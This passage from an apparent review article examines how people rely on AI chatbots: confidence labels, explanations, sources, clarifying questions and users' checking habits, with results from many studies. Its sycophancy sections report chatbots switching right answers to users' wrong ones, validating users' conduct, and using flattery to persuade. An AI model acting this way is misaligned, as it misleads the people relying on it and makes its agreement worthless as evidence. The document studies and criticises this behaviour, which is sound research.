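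Microsoft has since included first-person hedging in its guidance for designers of AI products, citing the experiment. It also warns designers that attempts to reduce over-reliance can backfire and tells them to test these attempts with their own users.

### High, medium and low

Confidence labels avoid some of the vagueness of prose, but people can follow them too closely. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, then showed them a simulated AI's answer to each, marked high, medium or low confidence, and let them change their own answers. The AI was right on half of the puzzles. On eight puzzles, the label matched the answer's accuracy, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. The label was misleading on seven and medium on the other five.

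The AI's advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when its confidence labels were high on right answers and low on wrong ones, but by only two points when the labels were reversed. Fregosi and colleagues measured misuse as, roughly, the number of people who gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one for each person who kept it. This ratio was 0.14 when the AI's wrong answer had a low label and 0.46 when it had a high one. They measured disuse as, roughly, the number of people who kept a wrong answer for each person who switched to the AI's right one. This ratio was 0.54 with a high label and 6.29 with a low one, so a low label on a right answer led most people who could have benefited from the advice to reject it.

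Fregosi and colleagues call the two sets of puzzles calibrated and miscalibrated, but the sets differ far more than a gap in expected calibration error (ECE) would suggest. The confidence labels were always right in the calibrated set and always backwards in the miscalibrated one. Participants had no way of knowing which set a puzzle belonged to. The high and low labels were right on only eight of 15 puzzles, so anyone who had known this would have ignored them. Participants may have trusted high labels and distrusted low ones throughout, which helped on some puzzles and hurt on others. This is a simpler explanation than the researchers' suggestion that participants sensed when a label was misleading.

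Calibrated confidence may not always be best. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), cited by Fregosi and colleagues, found that an AI sometimes helped people more when it overstated its confidence. This makes sense if people give good advice too little weight, as Bartlett and McCarley's participants did, because the exaggeration corrects their disuse. But the same exaggeration will lead people who already trust the AI to misuse its advice.

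### Percentages, sources and colours

The largest comparison of formats found only small effects. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question on gardening, mechanics or medicine. Some saw a confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, or a percentage (85% or 30%). Others saw source icons, with or without a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, or no indicator. Half the answers were wrong, including one that gave the starting dose of a blood-pressure drug as 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

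People shown a high-confidence indicator rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, and those shown a low-confidence indicator rated it at 3.62. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by the same amount. The indicator's effect was about the same in every format, and a low-confidence indicator reduced belief in right answers about as much as in wrong ones. Warren and colleagues collected ratings and did not observe what people would have done with the advice, so the experiment shows a risk of disuse but did not measure disuse itself.

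Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. Average trust rose by about half a point if the answer was right and fell by 1.4 points if it was wrong. The fall was larger when the chatbot had shown high confidence, but this penalty for confident errors depends on people finding out that the answer was wrong.

Percentages look more precise than words, and most of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred them. But interviewees disagreed about what "85% confident" meant. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer. Someone who believes this has a reason not to check the answer themselves, even though the figure should prompt them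 to. In the experiment, percentages produced slightly less initial trust than labels did.

Colouring parts of an answer by certainty seems well suited to answers that are partly right. Kellij and Kerstholt, in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, found that it had no effect on trust. Their 606 participants watched a video of a first responder consulting a chatbot about an emergency. Some were told nothing about the chatbot's reliability, some were told it was about 75% correct, and some were told this and also saw dark blue text for information that was about 75% certain and light blue for 25%. Average trust was between 4.7 and 5.0 on a seven-point scale in every group.

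People may have learned little from the 75% figure because they already assumed the chatbot was roughly that reliable. Those given no information estimated its reliability at about 69%, and those given the figure estimated about 70%. The questionnaire also measured trust in the chatbot as a whole, whereas the colours should have changed how much people believed individual statements, so a reader could have used the colours perfectly and still given the same overall rating.

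Marking uncertainty in specific parts of an answer can also have the wrong effect. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking individual words or fragments as uncertain made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at detecting its errors. Marking uncertainty on relations within an answer led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, perhaps because they treated the marks as a substitute for checking. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting uncertain passages instead reduced over-reliance, but also made people reject more correct answers.

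The confidence an AI expresses can also affect how sure people are of themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which participants' confidence in their own judgement followed the AI's expressed confidence, and stayed higher after a confident AI was gone. Telling participants immediately whether they had been right weakened this influence but did not remove it. Because reliance depends partly on how people compare an aid with themselves, a display of confidence that changes how they see both may have unpredictable effects.

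## When a chatbot agrees with the user or sounds warm

An alarm responds to what its sensor measures, whatever the operator thinks, but a chatbot's answer depends on the whole conversation, including any opinion the user has expressed. The user's mistakes can therefore lead to mistakes in the answer. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Deferring to the user changes the content of the advice, while flattery may change only how it sounds. Warmth, meaning a friendly and emotional style, can also affect reliance without changing the content.

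### What agreement is worth

Suppose a user is right on 60% of two-option questions, a chatbot is right on 90% when asked neutrally, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, both are right on 54 and both are wrong on 4, so they agree on 58. When they agree, the user is right on 54 of those 58 questions, or about 93%.

Now suppose the user states an answer first, and the chatbot switches to the user's answer in half of the 42 cases where it would have disagreed. The chatbot was right in 36 of the 42 and the user in six, so switching adds 18 agreements on wrong answers and three on right ones. The two now agree on 79 questions, and the user is right on 57 of them, or about 72%. Each agreement looks the same to the user as before, but it is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

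| How often the chatbot gives way | Agreements per 100 questions | User right when it agrees | Chatbot's final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 58 | 93% | 90% |
| In a quarter of disagreements | 68.5 | 81% | 82.5% |
| In half | 79 | 72% | 75% |
| Always | 100 | 60% | 60% |

A chatbot that gives way in half of its disagreements with the user is right on 95% of the questions the user has right, but on only 45% of those the user has wrong. Someone who correctly put its overall accuracy at 75% would therefore trust it too much on the questions they had wrong. When the chatbot still disagrees, it is right in 18 of 21 cases (86%), the same proportion as if it never gave way. A user who dismissed these objections because the chatbot was "just a flatterer" would be disusing it.

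Deference can also make a chatbot seem more accurate than it is. Pescetelli and Yeung found that when people aren't told which answers are correct, they judge advisers partly by how often the advisers agree with them. An independent adviser, however accurate, would agree with this user on no more than about 60 questions in 100, so 79 agreements should arouse suspicion. But if the user believed they were right 85% of the time, they would conclude from those 79 agreements that the chatbot was about 91% accurate.

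Feedback would help, because the user could learn that the chatbot is right only 72% of the time when it agrees with them. A device that answered only "A" or "B" could have the same problem if it took the user's guess as an input. Conversation makes the problem common because people often reveal which answer they favour by how they ask.

### How often models give way

Changing an answer under pressure sometimes corrects a mistake. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) separates regressive sycophancy, in which a model goes from right to wrong, from progressive sycophancy, in which it goes from wrong to right. The chatbot in the example makes 18 regressive changes and three progressive ones. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models also move towards answers attributed to other sources, and move further when the source is described as more accurate. It suggests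 that factual sycophancy means giving the user's opinion too much weight. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time should keep its answer when a user who is right 60% of the time disagrees, because its answer is still 86% likely to be right. If the user were right 95% of the time, the chatbot should switch to the user's answer.

Measured rates of sycophancy vary with the test. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite a 2025 study that found sycophancy in 58.2% of medical and mathematical cases, although models changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%. They also cite another 2025 study, in which statements such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with false beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families.

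In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested one model, GPT-5.4-mini, with four sets of instructions. On general-knowledge questions that revealed no opinion, all four versions got between 53% and 54% right. In a second test, a simulated user repeatedly argued against the model's answers.

| Instructions | Right on neutral questions | Right after repeated pressure |
|---|---|---|
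| Put accuracy before agreement | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| None about style (the default) | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Be supportive and disagree gently | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Agree even at the expense of accuracy | 53.6% | 8.7% |

The two tests used different questions, so results can be compared only within each column. That comparison shows that models with the same ordinary accuracy score can behave very differently towards a user with an opinion. Milder pressure had less effect. The most agreeable version made wrong changes in 9.7% of cases when the user suggested a wrong answer, and in 15.4% when the user questioned its first answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cautions that all such rates combine the influence of the user's claim with how stable the model's answer already was.

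Chatbots may be deferring less to users on factual questions while still approving of their conduct. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found hardly any sycophancy when it ran older factual tests on recent models. In a sample of only ten personal questions, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 validated the user 80% of the time, compared with 30% for people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger test, giving 11 models posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

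Researchers can also detect deference by describing the same conflict to a model from each side in turn, which doesn't require them to decide who is right. If the model clears whichever side is asking of blame, the user learns very little from its answer. Naveed and Fain found that the default GPT-5.4-mini cleared both parties in 25% of 1,591 pairs of accounts. In an earlier test of 11 models, cited in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, the figure was 48%.

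### Effects on confidence and decisions

A chatbot can mislead users by deferring to them, even when everything it says is true. Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out a rule for sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence in the guess. Between rounds, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave them another set that fitted the rule.

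Suppose someone guesses that the rule is "even numbers that go up by two" and the chatbot offers 8-10-12 as an example. If the chatbot drew at random from the sets of even numbers up to 20 that the true rule allows, this set would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing. If it drew from the sets that the guess allows, the chance would be 1 in 8. Someone who assumes a random draw would therefore reasonably treat the example as strong support for the guess. But if the chatbot chose the example to match the guess, the same example would have appeared whichever rule was true, so it supports neither.

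| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions (the default) | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 |

People who used the default chatbot grew more confident, although about 94% of them were wrong. Most of those who saw random examples also failed, but they no longer believed their guesses. The size of this difference is uncertain because 16% of the random group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. The default chatbot may also have produced regular sequences because they suited a number game. Batista and Griffiths did not establish the cause, but its users would have been misled either way.

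In other decisions, a chatbot has more chances to tell people something they had not considered. Conlon and Schwardmann (*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 2026) had 1,510 people each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as investing money, estimating a tax bill or sharing a payment with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either without a chatbot, after a chat of about three minutes with a default chatbot, or after a chat with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

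The default chatbot supported the user's leaning in 62% of the considerations it raised. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than when they decided alone. Their errors on tasks with a right answer also shrank by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, and 82% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push choices further apart. The most likely explanation for the result is that users would otherwise have missed some of the other 38% of considerations.

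The more agreeable chatbot, whose considerations supported the user 77% of the time, removed nearly all of this convergence but did not push people further apart than deciding alone did. It made them more certain than the default chatbot did and reduced their errors less, although the difference in errors was not always statistically significant.

These results are good evidence that ordinary sycophancy need not make advice worse than no advice. They do not show that every choice improved, because on matters of taste two people's choices can become more similar without either getting better. Participants also had little reason to defend their self-image in most of the decisions, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm when identity or ego is at stake.

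In one of three experiments by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those whose chatbot took their side rated how right they were about one point higher on a seven-point scale than those whose chatbot did not. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends.

However, the researchers compared the sycophantic chatbot with a critical one rather than a neutral one. According to the 2025 preprint of the same paper, they instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore shows that people's judgements follow the side a chatbot takes, but not how far ordinary sycophancy moves them from the view they would have reached alone. Nobody knew who had been at fault, either, so some people whom the critical chatbot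 persuaded to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The other two experiments, with 1,605 people, used disputes in which Reddit readers had judged the writer to be wrong. Participants imagined themselves as the writer, and those who read an affirming reply felt 62% more in the right in one experiment and 43% more in the other than those who read a critical reply. In these experiments, the affirming reply therefore moved people away from the Reddit readers' judgement.

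### Whether people prefer to be agreed with

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment rated their likelihood of using the chatbot again 13% higher if it had taken their side. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, by contrast, people were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again after chatting with the more agreeable one than after chatting with the default.

Naveed and Fain's experiments help to reconcile the two. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions with one of their four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. On five-point scales, the version instructed to put accuracy first averaged 3.73 for trust and 3.76 for satisfaction, against 4.26 and 4.41 for the default. Ratings of the default and the two more agreeable versions did not differ significantly. People seem to dislike an adviser that is more critical than the chatbots they are used to, but not to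 prefer one that is more agreeable. Those chatbots already agree with users a lot, since all 54 other models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it.

Lower trust in the version that best withstood pressure could lead to disuse. But the participants were discussing opinions and never saw how well it defended correct facts. The instructions also changed its tone, not just its readiness to disagree, so its tone may have lowered their trust. In a separate experiment, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the four versions. The quality of their final drafts did not differ significantly between versions, including the one people liked least.

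Over time, being agreed with may change where people go for advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. After the three weeks, users were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from a sycophantic chatbot as from close friends and family. Most people who could choose a style preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. Using a chatbot this way is not misuse if people want comfort, unless they take the comfort as evidence that they are right.

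### Warmth and flattery

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) isolated the effect of a chatbot's tone by keeping its advice the same. In the study, 199 people answered six difficult multiple-choice questions, and the chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. For half of the participants, it delivered the same answers with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" Everyone could search the web, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

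Warmth roughly doubled the odds that a person would agree with a wrong answer (p = 0.030), and Yazan and colleagues conclude that it amplifies over-reliance. But its estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Like the longer explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, warmth seems to have made people more willing to accept any answer, which would increase misuse but reduce disuse. Warmth had no significant effect on accuracy, even when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because some of the people it persuaded would otherwise have chosen a different wrong option.

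Warmth did not significantly affect whether people checked the answers. That depended mainly on the person, with 82 participants visiting other websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots in general checked much less, though the researchers measured this trust after the task, and the task may have influenced it. People were as likely to check right answers as wrong ones. Most participants were thus following a habit, when they would have done better to focus on checking the doubtful answers. Suspicion was no more reliable, since people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot often rejected its right answers.

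Flattery may also help a chatbot persuade people who disagree with it. Jones and colleagues had chatbots argue for assigned answers and used a language model to label the tactics in 3,563 conversations. When participants initially disagreed, flattery was associated with 1.55 times the odds of persuasion, or 1.83 times after controlling for other tactics. Flattery in the chatbot's opening message was associated with 2.49 times the odds, equivalent to a chance of persuasion of about 85% rather than 70%.

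Flattery was not randomly assigned, so it may partly reflect how receptive participants already seemed. Looking only at opening messages and controlling for what the participant had written first reduces this problem but does not remove it. Flattery is clearly not essential to persuasion, since GPT-5 was highly persuasive despite flattering participants in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

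Tone matters less for some outcomes than for others. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a warm, human-like style had no significant effect on how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. Which side the reply took had a large effect on both. Outside experiments, warmth and agreement may be hard to separate. *Pander Score* (2026) cites a *Nature* paper from the same year whose title states that training models to be warm "can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy".

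### How far trust in automation covers this

Human factors researchers could reply that none of this is new. Lee and See hold that people come to trust automation by reasoning about its performance, by analogy with things they already know, and through feelings, which they describe as a powerful influence on trust. Psychologists have known since the 1950s that a likeable source is more persuasive. On this view, a warm chatbot is an aid with a pleasant manner, and people overtrust it when that manner raises their trust higher than its accuracy warrants.

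The reply largely succeeds for warmth and flattery. Both act on the user's trust and can leave the advice itself unchanged, so the standard definitions of calibration, misuse and disuse still apply. Yazan and colleagues' results fit this account well.

Deference is different because it changes the chatbot's accuracy. The chatbot in the worked example is right 95% of the time when the user is right and 45% when the user is wrong. To calibrate their trust in each answer, the user would need to know whether they were already right, which is what they were asking the chatbot. This problem would remain even if the user felt nothing towards the chatbot.

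Part of the older theory can still be adapted. Its analysis of an alarm and a person as two detectors shows that a second opinion is less valuable when the two share errors. Users could also treat agreement and disagreement as two outputs with separate predictive values (72% and 86% in the example), as operators should with alarms and silence. But these values depend on how often the user is right, how strongly the user states a view and how readily the model changes its answer to match. One person's experience may therefore be a poor guide for another person, or for the same person on a new subject.

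The user can counter this by withholding their own opinion until the chatbot has answered, which an alarm's operator never needs to do. In the example, this restores the value of agreement from 72% to 93%. It is harder in a long conversation, where earlier messages may already have revealed what the user hopes to hear.

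## Explanations, sources and the cost of checking an answer

A user who cannot tell from a chatbot's tone or stated confidence whether an answer is right can still check it. A successful check also gives the user feedback, which most conversations with chatbots lack. Explanations can make checking easier by giving the reader a chance to find a mistake in the reasons for an answer. In experiments, they have sometimes helped people catch errors and sometimes made errors more convincing.

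### When an explanation makes checking worthwhile

Checking any aid is worthwhile only if the expected loss from its errors outweighs the time and effort of checking. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) applies this reasoning to explanations. On this account, people choose between relying on an AI's answer, checking it and doing the task themselves, and an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task.

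Suppose a question takes 20 minutes to research, a chatbot answers it wrongly 10% of the time, and acting on a wrong answer wastes 100 minutes. Relying on the chatbot loses 10 minutes on average, so it is better than doing the research. Now suppose the chatbot also points to a passage that settles the question in two minutes. Checking the passage, and doing the research in the one case in ten where the answer is wrong, takes four minutes on average, so checking is now the best choice. If the chatbot instead gave an explanation that took 20 minutes to verify, relying on the answer without checking would still be best.

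Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. Participants learned the right answers during training but not in the main part of the experiment.

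The highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest ones, which were 50 squares wide. Written directions ("left, up, right") were no better than no explanation. When the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw that version. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

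This account could become circular if researchers explained every failure to check by assuming that checking took too much effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore measured how many credits, out of 100, people would give up to avoid effort. As the account predicts, participants gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

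The hypotheses concerned over-reliance, but in an exploratory analysis, explanations also raised overall accuracy in the largest mazes, so any increase in disuse there was too small to cancel the benefit. A greater limitation is that every wrong explanation contained a visible error. When a chatbot explains a wrong answer, an ordinary reader may find no error in the explanation.

### Explanations that make any answer more acceptable

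Earlier experiments had found that explanations made people more willing to accept advice whether it was right or wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the people. Everyone who had its help saw its recommendation and a confidence figure, and some also saw an explanation. The explanations were highlighted words or phrases for reviews and short written arguments for logic questions.

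People judged 89% of beer reviews correctly when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights supporting the recommendation. Despite these similar averages, explaining the AI's recommendation tended to make people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, on both the beer reviews and the logic questions. Explanations thus reduced disuse and increased misuse. Participants learned the right answer after each review, so a lack of feedback cannot explain the effect. Highlights also produced the effect, so it does not require written explanations.

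Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that judging a review was too easy for an explanation to save much effort, and that the arguments about logic questions were too hard to check. Both suggestions fit their account, but came after the results were known.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reached a similar conclusion by comparing 29 results from earlier studies on whether a person and an AI together did better than either alone. They did better together in all five cases where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the answer. They did not in 21 of the other 24, and in the remaining three it was unclear whether the explanation had contributed. Fok and Weld classified the explanations when the results were already available, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

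A useful explanation has been compared to the solution of a hard puzzle. Finding a way to colour the points of a large network with three colours so that no neighbouring points match can take a very long time, but anyone can quickly check a finished colouring. Highlighting the words that influenced an AI's judgement of a review doesn't make that judgement similarly quick to check. Even if the highlights accurately reflect how the AI reached its judgement, the reader still has to judge the review.

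An answer can also be right even when its explanation fails a check. If an AI's route crosses a wall, another route to the same exit may still exist. Similarly, a chatbot can give a bad argument for a true conclusion. A user who rejects every answer with a flawed explanation will therefore reject some right ones, which is a form of disuse.

### Explanations and sources in chatbot answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and sources separately in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Their 308 participants each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from "Theta", an imaginary chatbot whose answers the researchers had prepared using real chatbots. Theta was right on four questions and wrong on four. Within each set of four, one answer had neither an explanation nor sources, one had an explanation, one had links to three sources, and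 one had both. Participants could open the links but not search the web, and they never learned whether an answer was right.

| What came with the answer | Accepted a wrong answer | Rejected a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 78% | 33% |
| Explanation | 83% | 22% |
| Sources | 68% | 27% |
| Both | 77% | 20% |

Without sources, explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers and, if anything, more likely to accept right ones. The figures for wrong answers overstate how many people Theta misled. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so many participants would probably have given the wrong answer anyway.

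The best format depends on how often the chatbot is right. If the rates in the table stayed the same and accepting a wrong answer were as bad as rejecting a right one, sources alone would produce the fewest mistakes for a chatbot that was right half the time. Above about 57% accuracy, sources with an explanation would be better, because the explanation would prevent more disuse than it caused misuse. If accepting a wrong answer were five times as bad as rejecting a right one, that threshold would rise to about 87%.

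Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link to a source, and 45 opened at least one on all four occasions. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% when people saw links but did not open them. People chose whether to click, so opening sources may not have caused the whole difference. Even after opening a source, people still gave Theta's wrong answer 63% of the time, although the sources were generally accurate and relevant.

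Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so the choice of questions may account for some of the difference.

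Noticing that 213 million is not two-thirds of 430 million would have taken little effort, so the effort of checking alone does not easily explain why so many people accepted these answers. Low stakes may have contributed, because participants received the same payment however well they did. They also had to notice that there was something to check. The blue line in the maze experiment drew attention to the error, whereas the contradiction in Theta's answer was in ordinary prose.

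Explanations also made people less likely to ask for more information. When Theta was right and gave only an answer, 71% of participants wrote a follow-up question. The share was 28% when Theta added an explanation and 13% when it added both an explanation and sources. When Theta was wrong, the figures were 65%, 28% and 26%.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people checked factual claims using either a language model's explanations or passages from a search engine. People relied too much on the model when its explanation was wrong. Si and colleagues concluded that such explanations may not reliably replace reading the passages, especially when errors are serious.

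### Clarifying questions

Chatbots increasingly ask users about their needs before answering. These questions can make the advice more suitable, but they may also lead users to think the chatbot has understood everything they asked for. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people making everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that had to be installed within a week. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. Each participant received one suitable recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement, such as a lock that could not be installed for two weeks. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find these errors without outside knowledge.

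| | No clarifying questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Suitable answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Answers with an error accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions opened sources for 37% of answers, compared with 46% in the other group, but this difference could be due to chance. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher, so their reliance changed without a measurable change in trust.

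Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the recommendations followed the preferences participants had expressed, while the other group received options chosen at random. But matching a preference, such as the style of a lock, does not make up for failing a requirement, such as a deadline. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted an answer whose error concerned something the chatbot had asked about, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere. They were also less likely to point out the first kind of error (23% against 37%). A question about one detail seems to have reassured them about a related requirement that the chatbot had ignored.

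### Checking in recorded conversations

Experiments show how people respond to answers that researchers have prepared, but not how often they question chatbots in ordinary use. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message, from 98,007 conversations. Some were conversations that people had shared publicly, and others came from ChatGPT users who had agreed to provide them for research. In 368,644 pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation.

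A language model sorted these responses into three groups. "Checking" meant asking for evidence, reasons or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?" "Challenging" meant disputing the answer or offering a correction, and "accepting" meant carrying on without visibly doing either. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers. In a sample, a human reviewer agreed with 89% of the model's "checking" labels and 92% of its "challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many cases the model had missed.

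Biswas and Lin also looked for evidence that users could inspect. In the same 368,644 pairs, 31.9% of answers appealed to an outside authority, using words such as "research" or "experts", but only 1.33% contained a web address. A small manual review found that about two-thirds of the detected appeals to authority were genuine. That would reduce the 31.9% to about 21%, still some 16 times the figure for web addresses. Answers that appealed to an authority were hardly more likely than others to contain an address.

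These figures describe the saved records, and users may have seen more sources on their screens. Records from Perplexity, an AI search service, preserve separate source lists, but those from ChatGPT and Gemini do not. Even in Perplexity's records, about 40% of answers with citation-like language had no source attached. A web address lets users check a claim, but the page may not support it.

Users' questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users checked or challenged at least 71% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when the first request concerned technical help (14%) than writing (5%). Users challenged 35% of answers that followed one they had challenged, compared with 10% of those that followed one they had accepted. About three-quarters of that gap remained when Biswas and Lin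 shuffled the order of replies within conversations, so it mostly reflects differences between conversations, and one challenge does not seem to have done much to prompt another.

The wording of answers was only weakly related to what users did next. When an answer expressed uncertainty, the odds that users checked it rather than accepted it were about 10% higher, and the odds that they challenged it were about 4% higher. Users were also more likely to check or challenge answers that contained web addresses, but users who already had doubts may have asked for the links, so this does not show that links make people suspicious.

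The transcripts cannot show whether 28.7% is too much questioning or too little, because Biswas and Lin did not know which answers were right. If 70% of the answers were right, users could have questioned nearly all the wrong ones or none of them. Questioning a right answer is disuse only if the user then rejects it. A user who opened a source, searched the web or asked a colleague before continuing would count as accepting the answer. The analysis also leaves out answers that received no reply, including those that users left the conversation to check and those they believed without checking.

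Surveys can cover checks that leave no trace in a transcript, though people may misreport what they do. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a global survey in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. In the paper's own survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, 11% described adjusting their trust to what was at stake. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put their trust at 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. Higher stakes make checking more worthwhile without making the answer less likely to be right, so this person may have been describing a sensible change in reliance as a change in trust.

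### Looking at a gauge and checking a chatbot

An operator who doubts an alarm can often look at the gauge it monitors. The gauge is nearby, a glance takes a second or two, and the operator knows what the reading should be. Manzey and colleagues found that people ignore far fewer alarms when they can check them, and checking can also reduce misuse by exposing false alarms.

The evidence for a chatbot's answer is usually outside the conversation. Even with a link, the user must open the page, find the relevant passage and judge whether it supports the claim. People often consult a chatbot because they do not know the subject, so they may be unable to recognise a bad source or a faulty argument. For someone without medical training, verifying a diagnosis may be as hard as making one. A device that gave one-word diagnoses without showing its evidence would be just as hard to check, so these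 problems are not all due to language. Free-form language does, however, add a plausible explanation that users can mistake for evidence.

Chatbots also make some checks easier, because a user can ask for reasons, sources or a simpler explanation, which an operator cannot ask of an alarm. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people do this with ChatGPT. Each participant answered three questions with its help, then tried the same questions again with suggested follow-up requests. In 44 of 47 cases the final answer stayed the same, yet confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. The sample was small, but the results suggest that further conversation can make people surer without making them more accurate.

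Follow-up requests were more useful when they led to outside evidence. One participant was calculating how many grains of rice would go on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and the participant found the error by checking sources. Across the two rounds, participants gave a right answer despite an error by ChatGPT 11 times, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. Designers may be able to encourage people to check sources. *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026), an experiment with 57 people searching for health information, found that a chatbot's persona could influence how often people used source pages.

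Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" is a much weaker check. The second answer comes from the same system, which may repeat its error or change a correct answer because the user seems to doubt it.

Computer code is among the easiest outputs to check, because a user can run it on cases where they already know the correct result, without relying on the chatbot's assessment of its own work. Code that passes may still fail on other cases. Users can sometimes make written advice easier to check by asking for evidence they can judge for themselves. Someone who wants to know whether a contract allows them to leave early could ask for the exact clause and compare it with the document. That takes a minute or two, while verifying a page of legal reasoning might take longer than reading the contract. The comparison would expose an invented clause, but it would not reveal a relevant clause that the chatbot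 had left out.

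## What wrong chatbot advice does to decisions, and whether the harm can be reduced

Doctors should be better than most people at catching a chatbot's mistakes, because they know the subject and can check the advice against the patient's notes. Researchers in Pakistan tested how well doctors catch such mistakes by planting errors in a chatbot's recommendations. Doctors who had access to the flawed recommendations scored lower. Critics dispute whether this shows automation bias, and the answer affects which remedies are worth trying.

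### A trial with planted errors

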